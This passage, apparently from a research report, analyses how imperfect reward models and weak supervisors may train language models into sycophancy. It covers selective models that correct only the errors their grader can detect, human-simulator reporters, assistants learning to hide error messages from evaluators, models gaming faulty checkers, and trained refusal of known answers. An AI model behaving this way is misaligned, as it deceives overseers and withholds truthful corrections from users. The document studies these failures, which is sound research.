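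On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. The share was similar for all three reward models, which ranged from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The correcting replies scored higher on average on the other 60–70%, so optimization would have made the model more truthful on most of the prompts.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, sampled N replies to each from a different model, and kept the reply with the highest score. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often where the gap was positive and less often where it was negative. This is good evidence for the link between reward and behaviour, because the gap was calculated from one model's replies and correctly predicted the effect of selecting among another's. A version of the second model with further reinforcement learning also agreed with the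 user more often than the version without it. This is weaker evidence because it compares only one pair of models.

The prompts differ from false-premise requests. A user who offers a guess and admits to being unsure leaves room for a correction, as in the comparisons by Sharma and colleagues. The experiment also did not test requests for a piece of work, such as a proof. Some prompts contain no false belief. In one of the three whose scores the paper plots, the user asks the model for its favourite colour and suggests blue.

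The model also wrote the two sets of replies under different instructions. One told it to support the user's stance without correcting them, and the other told it to put factual accuracy first. The sets may differ in tone and length as well as in agreement, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for this. Length could matter because reward models don't seem to separate it from agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Beigi and colleagues that when a model learned to exploit a reward model's bias towards either sycophancy or length, it also came to exploit the other.

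Hedging can also lower the reward for a correct challenge. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a standard leaderboard. The models' accuracy in picking correct answers fell by an average of 22.6% when those answers expressed uncertainty. A correct challenge that begins "I'm not certain, but I don't think the Court overruled this" could lose to a confident falsehood for that reason alone. The researchers also found that sycophancy persists in these newer reward models, and classed it among the biases that resist the simple correction they used for length and hedging.

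A positive gap could mean that a reward model couldn't identify the right answer or that it had learned to favour agreement. A reward model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones, and had no preference for agreement, would still score the wrong answer higher on about half the prompts by chance. A rate of 30–40% could therefore come largely from failure to identify the right answer. The smallest reward model in the experiment was a DeBERTa model, a type that Fein and colleagues found did no better than chance at choosing correct answers to school mathematics problems. Scoring the same answers without the user's suggestion would help separate the two causes. If the wrong answer still scores higher, the reward model probably can't identify the right one. If the wrong answer loses its advantage, the reward model was probably responding to the agreement.

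### Raters who share the mistake

Shapira and colleagues suggest that human raters may favour agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. The second case, which they call self-agreement, is the ignorance that lowers d.

If self-agreement is a large part of the problem, the problem should be worst when people grade replies to their own prompts. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this arrangement produces more sycophantic models than independent rating does, but they have not tested it. The conjecture is plausible for sincere requests with false premises. Someone who asks why the Court overruled a decision presumably believes that it did and has almost no chance of noticing the error unaided, while an independent rater may know better. But the author of a specialist request may know the subject far better than a hired rater, and so be better able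 to check a challenge.

The paper also presents its analysis as support for replacing human feedback with explicit rules or oversight by models. This would help with raters who like agreement, but not necessarily with raters who don't know a premise is false, since an LLM judge that misses the falsehood creates the same reward gap as a person who misses it. The paper's proposed penalty on agreement has a similar limit, because applying it requires knowing which stances are false.

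### A model that misjudges its grader

In the analysis so far, the model has no beliefs about its supervisor. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats it as an agent that learns what its supervisor approves of. The paper shows that if the agent's beliefs about the supervisor are too simple, sycophancy can persist even when honesty earns more reward.

In their model, the grader approves of a sycophantic reply with probability p_S and of an honest one with probability p_H. The agent assumes that these two probabilities add up to 1. It believes that the grader approves of agreement with probability θ and of honesty with probability 1 − θ, so it cannot represent a grader who usually approves of both. It sets θ to the value that best fits its experience, which is

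θ = s·p_S + (1 − s)(1 − p_H)

where s is the share of its replies that agree with the user. It then agrees if θ is above one half and gives honest replies if θ is below.

Suppose a lenient grader approves of 90% of honest replies and 70% of sycophantic ones. An agent that always agrees gets 70% approval and infers that honesty would get only 30%, so it keeps agreeing, even though honesty would actually get 90%. An agent that is always honest also has no reason to change, because it gets 90% approval and infers that agreeing would get 10%. With a harsh grader, who approves of 40% of honest replies and 20% of sycophantic ones, the agent keeps switching, because whatever it has just been doing looks worse than the alternative.

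An agent with an accurate picture of its grader settles on honesty whenever p_H > p_S. For the agent in this model, honesty is the only stable outcome when p_H is above one half and p_S is below it. With the simple supervisor, p_H is d and p_S is 1 − d, so both conditions reduce to d > 0.5. The trap requires a grader who is lenient or harsh towards both kinds of reply. Leniency is realistic, because LLM judges often pass wrong answers and the stronger ones rarely reject right ones.

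Xu and colleagues tested these predictions on six model families, including versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. Each model made 50 choices in a row, with its last ten outcomes in the prompt, under 100 combinations of approval rates. The results broadly matched the theory. Models settled on honesty at the approval rates where the theory predicted they would, varied widely between runs when both approval rates were high, and switched most often when both were low.

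However, these models learned from the history in their prompts, and their weights did not change. The kind of reinforcement learning that Rad and colleagues studied compares several replies to the same request. A lenient grader raises the average score along with the individual scores, so the difference in reward between replies still determines the direction of training. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how a model adapts to feedback during a conversation than about how training changes it.

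Models may accept some false claims because they give too much weight to claims in their prompts generally, including users' false beliefs, rather than because they were rewarded for pleasing users. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that models moved their answers towards claims from every type of source tested, not only users, and moved further when the prompt described the source as more accurate. A model could therefore accept many false premises before any supervisor had rewarded it for doing so. Removing the reward gap would stop training from adding to that acceptance, but reducing it would require rewarding challenges more than acceptance.

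## What a model carries from its grader to new questions

The reward gap applies to requests that supervisors grade, but a deployed model mostly answers requests that no supervisor has graded. The damage from bad grades therefore depends on how widely they affect the model's answers to those other requests. When supervisors mark a model down for correctly saying that the Court never overruled a certain decision, the model might learn to accept the claim that it did, to accept false claims about case law in general, or to stop challenging premises altogether.

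### Scattered and patterned errors

A grading error is scattered if nothing in the request or the reply predicts it, as when a rater clicks the wrong button. It is patterned if it depends on something the model can recognize, such as the subject of the request or the form of the reply. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, draw much the same distinction between random and systematic errors, and point out that a model can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones. The corrupted rewards that Rad and colleagues used were scattered. A supervisor who misses most false premises in case law but few in arithmetic makes patterned errors.

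Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies of faulty grading in reinforcement learning and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. This helps reconcile two papers with opposite titles, *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026). According to Gupta and Joshi, the first result concerns random flips of the reward, and the second concerns wrong reference answers that follow the model's own mistakes. Both papers acknowledge that real graders' errors are not purely random.

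A similar split appears outside reinforcement learning. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both right and wrong solutions. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters assigned 59% of the probability to the correct solution, where 50% would mean no preference. When the wrong solutions followed a coherent false rule, models of every size failed to filter it out.

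### An experiment with short factual questions

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports the most direct test of what a model carries from its grader to new questions. In 814 reinforcement-learning runs, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had the higher expected score only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. Each run used 750 questions for training and about 750 others for testing.

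Three of the graders had most or all of the answers: an answer key, a judge given the reference answer, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger model. Five judges roughly the same size as the trained models were given only the question and the proposed answer, and returned a probability that the answer was correct. The researchers also built graders whose errors they placed by hand.

By default, a judge accepts any answer it rates above 50%. At this setting, the Qwen judge accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models it trained learned to answer nearly everything. To teach models to abstain, the researchers raised each judge's threshold until it accepted only 50% or 35% of the untrained model's answers. They also tried a more moderate threshold, the key-matched cut, at which a judge accepts as many answers as are correct according to the answer key.

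A strict cut makes a judge reject answers that it rates as probably right. At the 35% cut, the Qwen judge accepted only Llama answers that it rated above 98%, so it rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic, which it rated at 96%. In a separate check on trivia questions, the same judge could correctly answer between two thirds and four fifths of the questions on which it had rejected a right answer, so its rejections came more from strictness than from a lack of knowledge. The supervisors in this report penalize correct replies for a different reason, but the trained model receives only the reward.

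### Errors about single answers

The wrong answers a model learned from its judge were mostly specific to the training questions. On those questions, a judge rewarded wrong answers from the model it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. The result was even clearer for a grader that followed no pattern and rewarded 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs, chosen by an arbitrary formula. After training, it rewarded 83–85% of its model's wrong answers on training questions and 35–36% on new ones, which is what chance would give.

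Correct grades on single answers didn't generalize far to new questions either. Models trained by the three well-informed graders chose which new questions to answer about as well as the untrained model could by sampling 32 answers per question and abstaining where those answers disagreed most. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one extra answer per hundred new questions. Yue and Vance's explanation is that a reward can only select among answers the model already gives, and the grader is absent when a new question arrives. The model can then rely only on its own confidence and whatever it has learned about kinds of question.

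The researchers put different errors on one scale by dividing their effect on new questions by their effect on training questions.

| Error in the grades | Share of the effect that reached new questions |
|---|---|
| Rewarding wrong answers picked by an arbitrary formula | 1% |
| Rejecting right answers on a random half of each type of question | 4% |
| Rewarding the wrong answers that one particular judge accepts | 9% |
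| Rejecting the right answers that a strict judge doubts | 17–27% |
| Rewarding wrong answers because they are long | 67% |
| Rejecting most right answers on certain types of question | 77–87% |

The errors that spread most follow something visible in the question or the answer, such as the type of question or the length. Models in other experiments have also carried a rewarded habit in the form of their answers to new subjects. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), several models that had learned to favour option A during mathematics training also chose it more often on a small set of general exam questions that had not appeared in training.

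### Twelve verdicts on capitals

PopQA, one of the study's three collections of factual questions, supplied 750 training questions, 17 of which asked for the capital of a former state, such as Yugoslavia. Llama answered 12 of the 17 correctly before training, and the Qwen judge at its 35% cut rejected 11 of those answers. Yue and Vance then asked for the capitals of 270 other former states, none of which had appeared in training. Before training, Llama answered 187 of these correctly. After training, it answered "I don't know" to 98% of those 187, though it still answered nearly all the questions about present-day states that it had previously answered correctly.

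The loss grew as the Qwen judge became stricter. The last column below gives the loss under a grader that rejected right answers at random and produced a similar overall refusal rate.

| Grader for Llama | Rejected, of the twelve correct training answers | All new PopQA questions refused | Known former-state capitals refused | Same, with random rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 0 | 10% | 2% | 2% |
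| Qwen judge, default | 2 | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Qwen judge, key-matched cut | 6 | 26% | 42% | 5% |
| Qwen judge, 50% cut | 8 | 48% | 88% | 33% |
| Qwen judge, 35% cut | 11 | 61% | 98% | 54% |

Strictness alone explains part of the loss at the 35% cut but little of it at the key-matched cut. To test whether the twelve verdicts caused the rest, the researchers copied the Qwen judge's key-matched rejections into a fixed grader and changed its verdicts on only those twelve answers. When the grader accepted all twelve, Llama refused 5% of the unseen former-state capitals it had known, compared with 90% when the grader rejected them all. Across three runs of each version, the refusal rates were 0%, 1% and 13% with the accepting grader and 79%, 93% and 100% with the rejecting one.

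This is strong causal evidence, although the twelve verdicts affected many more than twelve replies. The model saw each question about five times and wrote eight replies each time, for a total of roughly 490 graded replies. Still, the twelve questions were only 1.6% of the training questions.

When a judge rejected most but not all answers to one kind of question, the trained model also tended to refuse the questions whose answers the judge would have accepted. At the 35% cut, Llama refused 62–95% of such questions about the capitals of former states, as graded by its own judge. When a judge rejected only a minority of answers, the trained model refused even fewer. The OLMo judge rejected 46% of Llama's correct answers about present-day states, but the model trained with that judge refused only 5% of those questions.

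The break-even point of one half may explain part of this. In a similar test at the 35% cut, with verdicts copied from the Mistral judge, Llama refused 31% of the unseen capitals when the grader rejected none of its twelve correct answers to former-state questions, and 85% when it rejected four. Llama had answered the other five former-state questions incorrectly, and this grader almost never rewarded wrong answers. Rejecting four correct answers therefore left about 8 of 17 rewarded, or 47%, and "I don't know" earns more when that share is below one half. The arithmetic fits this one case, but an expected-reward rule that Yue and Vance tested more widely did not explain the differences between judges.

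The effect extended beyond capitals. Judges had also rejected many right answers to questions of the form "In what country is X?" Before training, Llama had answered some new questions of this kind correctly and almost unanimously. Models trained by strict judges refused 83% of them, compared with 42% for models trained with random rejections of similar strictness and 3% for models trained with the answer key.

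### Withheld answers

Training had mainly changed whether Llama would answer, and left its knowledge of the capitals largely intact. When the researchers prevented the trained model from producing "I don't know" or a variant, it correctly named 94% of the capitals it had refused to give. It sometimes named an earlier capital for the Ottoman Empire, but its answers for the Roman Empire, Yugoslavia and Austria-Hungary were the same as before training.

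How much knowledge survives depends on the training. All the main runs included a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. In runs without it, 22–94% of the answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by about half. Four Qwen runs with a penalty also ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. With that reply blocked, those models were right on only 4% of questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. Long or aggressive training against corrections could therefore erase some of the knowledge behind them as well as suppress them, and a test of suppression would have to distinguish lost knowledge from suppressed corrections.

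The collapsed runs had learned from a faulty answer key. On NQ-open, another of the three collections, the key graded answers by matching short strings and rejected 37–39% of the answers that a closer audit counted as right. The rejections were spread across all kinds of questions, and the models learned to refuse in general. Scattered rejections can therefore also do damage when they are common enough, because the model can still learn that answering tends to score badly.

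### Why juries and averages miss the loss

Taking a majority vote among several judges did not help here. Yue and Vance combined five judges and set the majority to the same 35% strictness, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The models trained on its verdicts refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the former-state capitals they had known. The judges came from different developers but tended to reject the same answers. When one judge rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of three others also rejected it 76–88% of the time. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar estimate, that nine frontier judges provide about as much information as two independent ones.

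Average scores also hid most of the loss. Across the three collections, models trained by strict judges refused 25.5 known answers per hundred new questions, and models trained with random rejections refused 26.6. The strict judges had mainly changed which questions the models refused. In the experiment that changed only the twelve verdicts, both versions of Llama refused 6–8% of new questions overall. Their scores differed by 2.6 points out of 100, which was more than the researchers had expected but too little to suggest that one version had lost nearly a whole category. Someone monitoring a single training run, with no second version to compare, would have had no reason to look for that loss.

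An average could hide in the same way that a model had stopped challenging some false premises, for instance if it no longer corrected those about case law but most of the test was arithmetic.

### A model graded by its own majority vote

If graders pass on their doubts but little of their knowledge, a grader without knowledge might do nearly as well. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers to each training question from the untrained model. If at least 20 agreed, they rewarded that answer, and otherwise they rewarded only "I don't know". This method needed no judge or labelled answers.

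Averaged over the two models and three collections, training on the model's own vote scored 0.2 points below training on the answer key, with a 95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above. After training on its own vote, Qwen refused only 9% of the questions about former-state capitals that it had known, and Llama refused 11%. The one large gap was for Qwen on TriviaQA, the third collection, where the method scored 3.4 points below the key. Qwen was overconfident there, and its most common answer was right half the time only when about 29 of the 32 samples agreed. Raising the required agreement from 20 samples to 27 closed the gap, but finding the right threshold requires some labelled questions.

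When a premise is false, such a vote would reward whichever response the model gives most often. If 24 of 32 replies challenge the premise, the vote would reward the challenge even when every available supervisor believes the premise. But it would reward acceptance if 24 replies accept the premise, even when the model gives the right verdict if asked directly. Gupta and Joshi report more generally that methods that stabilize self-grading without outside information can delay a collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong.

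### From refused answers to withheld challenges

Yue and Vance did not study false premises, so applying their result to premise challenges is an inference, based on two features that the cases seem to share.

*Knowing but Not Correcting* (2026) sorts 300 false premises into seven categories, including false attributions and product versions that don't exist. A supervisor's ignorance probably also falls into categories, because someone who cannot tell whether the Court overruled one decision usually cannot tell for another. But the model also has to recognize the category. Llama could recognize a former state from its name, but "Explain why the Court overruled this decision" has the same wording whether the premise is true or false, so training might link the penalties to the whole subject of overruled decisions. It might also link them to the model's own recognition that a premise is false,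 in which case their effect could spread across subjects.

The other feature is that a premise challenge is a recognizable form of reply, and models readily drop a form that a grader rejects. Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic with a checker that rejected correct answers if they contained a common formatting mark, and the models stopped using the mark. When another checker rejected every answer in English, a Qwen model switched to Chinese, and an OLMo model filled its replies with repeated words that caused the language detector to misclassify them.

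Those models kept solving the problems and changed only how they presented the answers. A model penalized for opening with "This is false" might similarly keep the correction but move it to the end or phrase it as a caveat. Whether it does would depend on what supervisors accept. A supervisor who believes that n² + n + 41 is always prime may object to the counterexample wherever it appears, and then the model can avoid the penalty only by leaving it out.

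Rewarding particular wording can also change more than the wording. Egashira and colleagues found that when a faulty checker accepted any reply containing the word "python", the model began writing code and making up the output, and its arithmetic accuracy collapsed. Penalizing the language of objection might similarly discourage the checking that leads to an objection, though no experiment has tested this.

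In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) come closest to testing whether training makes a model stop objecting. They trained four models on competition mathematics, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". In the basic version of the training, every question had an answer. They then tested the models on mathematics problems that they had made unanswerable by deleting key information or introducing impossible conditions. They also used unanswerable factual questions such as "where are all aliens located?", which assumes that aliens exist.

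After training, the models said "I don't know" to 0–2% of the altered mathematics problems and 1–16% of the factual questions, although every prompt in the altered set told them to say so if they didn't know. The training contained no factual questions, so the drop in such replies extended well beyond the subject of the training. Rewarding "I don't know" also affected answers to factual questions. When the researchers replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded that reply to them, the three larger models gave it to 70–99% of the factual questions, but the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave it to only 35%.

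This experiment makes the inference more plausible, because the unrewarded reply was a way of declining to answer a defective question. That reply is still weaker than a premise challenge, since "I don't know" does not identify what is wrong. The experiment also complicates the explanation, because the grader in the basic version made no mistakes. Refusing to answer a sound question deserved no reward, and the models never saw a question on which declining was rewarded. A model could therefore stop challenging false premises after training on sound requests alone, so the absence of challenges would not show that a supervisor had penalized correct ones.

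The capitals experiment also differs from premise challenges in ways that limit the inference. Graders there penalized answering, and the model settled on one fixed reply that always earned 0.5. A model that avoids premise challenges has to write a new literal answer each time, which may make the change harder to learn. But models already answer most requests literally and usually earn good grades for it, which may make the change easier. The effect also depends on how strict the grader is. At the default threshold, judges rejected few right answers and had almost no effect on how the model answered new questions, so occasional penalties for correct challenges may not spread noticeably. In another test by Yue and Vance, a grader that rejected 80% of the right answers of one type raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by only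 10.

The evidence is also narrow. Yue and Vance had two to six runs for each combination of grader and model, and three smaller models showed the same spread more weakly. They did not establish the effect for open-ended replies. In a first attempt, two untrained models could comply with or refuse 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests, and two judges scored the replies. The judges' rejections of harmless replies did not concentrate in any category, so the task could not test the mechanism, and Yue and Vance trained no models on it. The whole field has a similar problem. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

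Penalties for correct challenges might affect behaviour unrelated to premises. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on false but harmless answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The more strongly the model had disbelieved the answers, the more often it gave misaligned replies to unrelated questions. In mathematics, the rate rose from 4% with mildly wrong training answers to over 60% with the most absurd ones. The researchers also taught the model single false facts about current events. Misalignment was generally greatest where the model stated the false fact while its internal activations still favoured the true one.

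A model that answers requests literally when it knows their premises are false is in a similar position. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues had the model imitate sets of answers that were all false, which is much harsher than reinforcement learning in which perhaps one request in twenty has a false premise. Their result is a reason to include unrelated questions when testing a model trained by weak supervisors, but it is only slight evidence that ordinary grading errors would have a similar effect.

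## Whether a stronger model can keep its own judgement under a weaker supervisor

A model that knows more than its supervisor could learn at least three habits from the supervisor's grades. A truthful model challenges every premise it knows to be false. A compliant model stops challenging premises and answers every request literally. A selective model challenges a false premise only when the supervisor would agree that it is false.

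Suppose the supervisor checks claims about primes by trying n = 0 to 9, and has no citator to show whether a court decision has been overruled. Asked to prove that n² + n + 41 is always prime, the truthful model gives the counterexample n = 40, while the compliant and selective models write a false proof. Asked why the Court overruled a decision that still stands, the truthful model replies that the Court never overruled it, while the other two make up a later case and a reason for the overruling.

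The selective model differs from the compliant one only where the supervisor can see the error. When asked to prove that n² + n + 5 is always prime, it points out that n = 4 gives 25. It writes a proof for n² + n + 11, though, because that formula first fails at n = 10 and the supervisor misses the error. If someone asks why the Supreme Court overruled *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against school segregation, the model objects only if the supervisor knows that *Brown* still stands.

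The table shows how a supervisor who gives 1 to replies that fit their beliefs and 0 to the rest would score each model on 100 false-premise requests.

| Model | Score if the supervisor detects 20 of the falsehoods | Score if the supervisor detects 60 | False premises corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 20 | 60 | All 100 |
| Compliant | 80 | 40 | None |
| Selective | 100 | 100 | Only those the supervisor detects |

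The truthful model scores higher than the compliant model only when the supervisor detects more than half of the false premises, but the selective model scores higher than both at any detection rate between 0 and 100%. A supervisor who catches most false premises, and so rewards challenges on average, could therefore still train a model to leave the rest uncorrected, if the model can tell which ones the supervisor will miss.

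The supervisor cannot fault the selective model, because they can only test it with false premises they already know about, and the model challenges those. It would also challenge true premises that the supervisor wrongly disbelieves, and the supervisor would count those challenges as correct. The model doesn't need to reason about the supervisor to behave this way. A habit of correcting errors that show up in small cases and accepting claims about obscure decisions would produce much the same replies.

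### Strong students of weak models

The best-known reason for optimism comes from an experiment at OpenAI. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models as stand-ins for human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels for a task, then had it label new examples. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes, and trained another copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best it could do. The models came from the GPT-4 family, and their pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude.

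Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

(student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

The ceiling is the accuracy of a copy of the student trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling is 85%, the student has recovered 15 of the 25 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or 60% of the gap. A student that reproduced its supervisor's answers, including the errors, would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

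| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | A confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size, each on the last one's labels |
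| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | Roughly 10%, almost never over 20% | First training the student to predict the text of the replies |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting, but the result was weakest for reward modelling, the task closest to the one in this report. Burns and colleagues also treated people's preferences as the correct labels for that task. If those people had missed a false premise, a student that recovered the whole performance gap would have learned to miss it too.

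The confidence loss is an extra training term that rewards the student for being confident in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. The method suits a model that is sure a premise is false when its supervisor is not. However, the tasks where it worked well required a choice between two labels. In open-ended writing, a model might be just as confident when it answers a request literally, and the term could then strengthen that habit.

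The students did copy some of their supervisors' mistakes. They agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, which is only possible if they shared errors. For example, if a supervisor is right on 70% of two-choice questions and the student gives the same answer on 80%, both must be wrong together on at least 10%. In the reward-modelling task, the accuracy of students much larger than their supervisors often rose at first and then fell before they had gone through the data once.

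Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to fit the labels. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data. In an initial experiment with artificial errors, students also did better when the errors were harder to imitate. These results are encouraging for a developer whose supervisors make errors that are hard for a strong model to predict.

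The models in this experiment are now several generations old, but results are still mixed. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels, and warns that confidently wrong labels can seriously mislead a student when the test questions differ from the training ones. It proposes using a model's internal activations to learn which weak labels to trust. That would help with false premises that the supervisor misses only if the activations show that they are false.

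### Why some errors average out

Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 claims about which decisions the Court has overruled, and gets 300 wrong. The student already knows the right answers from pretraining. Those answers match 70% of the labels, and if the errors are scattered, no other rule the student could learn will match new labels better. A student that settles on the right answers will be correct on all 1,000 claims, compared with the supervisor's 700.

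Now suppose the supervisor makes the same number of errors, but all by accepting false claims about decisions from before 1900. Telling the truth still matches 70% of the labels, but accepting every claim about a pre-1900 decision and otherwise telling the truth matches all of them. The more labels the student sees, the stronger the evidence for that second rule, whereas more labels from the first supervisor would only have strengthened the evidence for telling the truth.

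Theoretical work since 2025 has made this distinction precise, mostly for models much simpler than language models. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyse students whose predictions are a linear function of their training labels, and measure error as squared error. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, the supervisors have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other. These figures follow if the student has an unavoidable error of 2 and the supervisor's error splits into parts of 4 and 1. A student that filters out the 4 has an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that filters out the 1 has an error of 2 + 4 = 6, which is higher than its supervisor's.

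A language model has read a great deal of text by people who are poorly informed about the Court, so it can presumably represent most of what such a person would believe. On this analysis, a student can inherit its supervisor's failure to notice a false premise. Whether it does is harder to say, because large networks are not linear learners, and Burns and colleagues found that students with more capacity copied fewer errors.

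Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can show, in general, whether training on a supervisor's labels will improve on that supervisor. They construct two situations with identical inputs, supervisors' labels and trained students, but training on a given supervisor's labels improves on that supervisor in one and makes things worse in the other. Only labels from someone who knows the truth can distinguish them. A developer who compares the student's answers with the supervisor's grades has the same problem, since a selective model would look ideal.

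Other results show the same division. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, derive a very favourable case in which the student's error shrinks in proportion to the square of the teacher's, so if the teacher's error falls by a factor of 10, the student's falls by a factor of 100. The teacher and student are simple two-layer networks of different widths, and under other targets or stopping times the improvement is smaller or disappears.

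*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), a study of linear regression, captures both possibilities in one formula. The student can filter out much of the teacher's random variation, but the teacher's "blind spots", the parts of the problem it cannot represent, limit the student's performance. To match such a teacher, the student has to discard information it could otherwise have learned. A teacher with blind spots is probably the closest formal counterpart to a supervisor who never notices false claims about case law.

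*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematic biases in teachers and data, and proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident. Like the confidence loss, this relies on the student being more confident in the truth than in the error it learned from its teacher. That may no longer be true of a student that has already learned to accept old overrulings.

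### The human simulator

Before anyone ran these experiments, researchers had described a model that reproduces its supervisor's mistakes. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, imagines an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault and can predict what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture still looks fine. To predict that picture correctly, the system must in some sense represent the tampering, and the researchers want it to answer truthfully when asked whether the diamond is still there.

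The obvious method is to train a part of the system, the reporter, on questions that people can answer confidently, then hope that it stays truthful on harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator puts what the system has worked out about the vault into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video and gives that as its answer. When the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

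If people label every training example correctly, both reporters fit the data equally well, and it is unclear which one training would produce. If people make any mistakes, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces them. Likewise, grades from a supervisor who misses some false premises favour the selective model over the truthful one. Grading only requests that the supervisor can check would remove that advantage, but the two models would then score equally, so training might still produce the selective one.

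This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can think of a plausible way for it to fail. They did not claim that ordinary training usually produces human simulators. *ELK prize results*, a follow-up from Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since a human simulator would tend to give the same answer whatever had really happened. But a reporter could pass that test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among explanations that a person would find believable.

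The findings of Burns and colleagues on larger students count somewhat against the worry, at least when the supervisor is a small network. But they caution that human errors may be much easier for future models to copy. Small models make odd errors that a larger model has had little reason to learn about, whereas future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say.

### Evaluators who see only part of the situation

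In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model can also change what the evaluator sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies an evaluator who has incomplete information and compares replies or actions by how good they seem. Ordinary training treats those comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything, so it maximizes how good the replies or actions seem to the evaluator.

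In the main example, an AI assistant installs software and an evaluator reads the log. If the installation may fail, the assistant can run it normally and risk a visible error, skip it, or run it and hide any error messages. When the log has no record of the installation, an evaluator who doesn't suspect concealment assumes that the assistant skipped it, and rates that above a visible failure. Training then teaches the assistant to hide errors. If the evaluator is suspicious enough of missing records, hiding errors no longer benefits the assistant.

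The same reasoning applies to the overruling request. Suppose a right reply is worth 1 and a wrong one −1, and a supervisor is 95% sure that the Court overruled the decision. If they accept a detailed answer whenever they accept its premise, they will value the invented answer at 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, although its real value is −1. They will value the correct challenge at −0.9, although its real value is 1. They therefore overestimate the invented answer by 1.9 and underestimate the challenge by the same amount.

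Lang and colleagues define two ways training on appearances can go wrong. Under deceptive inflation, a model looks better to the evaluator than an ideal model would, and the evaluator also overestimates it more. Under overjustification, the evaluator underestimates the model less than it would an ideal one, but the model's real performance is worse because it spends effort to make a good impression. A model that listed hundreds of later cases after every challenge, when a two-line correction would have served the reader better, would be overjustifying. They prove in Theorem 4.5 that a model that is the best by appearances but not in reality must have at least one of these faults when compared with a model that is the best in reality but not by appearances.

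The theorem covers evaluators who choose between options by expected value, with some random error, and whose observations are determined by what actually happened. Lang and colleagues set aside cases where a model influences its evaluator by describing the world to them. A literal answer does this, and a persuasive false proof may leave a supervisor more confident in the premise than before. The theory is therefore probably too optimistic about false premises.

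The same paper offers a partial remedy. Training can correct for the evaluator's limited view if the developer knows what the evaluator believes after each observation. In four small simulated cases, ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while training with this correction found it in three. The researchers attribute one of those successes to luck, because the evaluator's choices did not contain enough information to identify the best behaviour. To use this method for false premises, the developer would have to know how likely a supervisor is to believe each premise. For example, they would need to know that a supervisor accepts almost any claim about an overruling.

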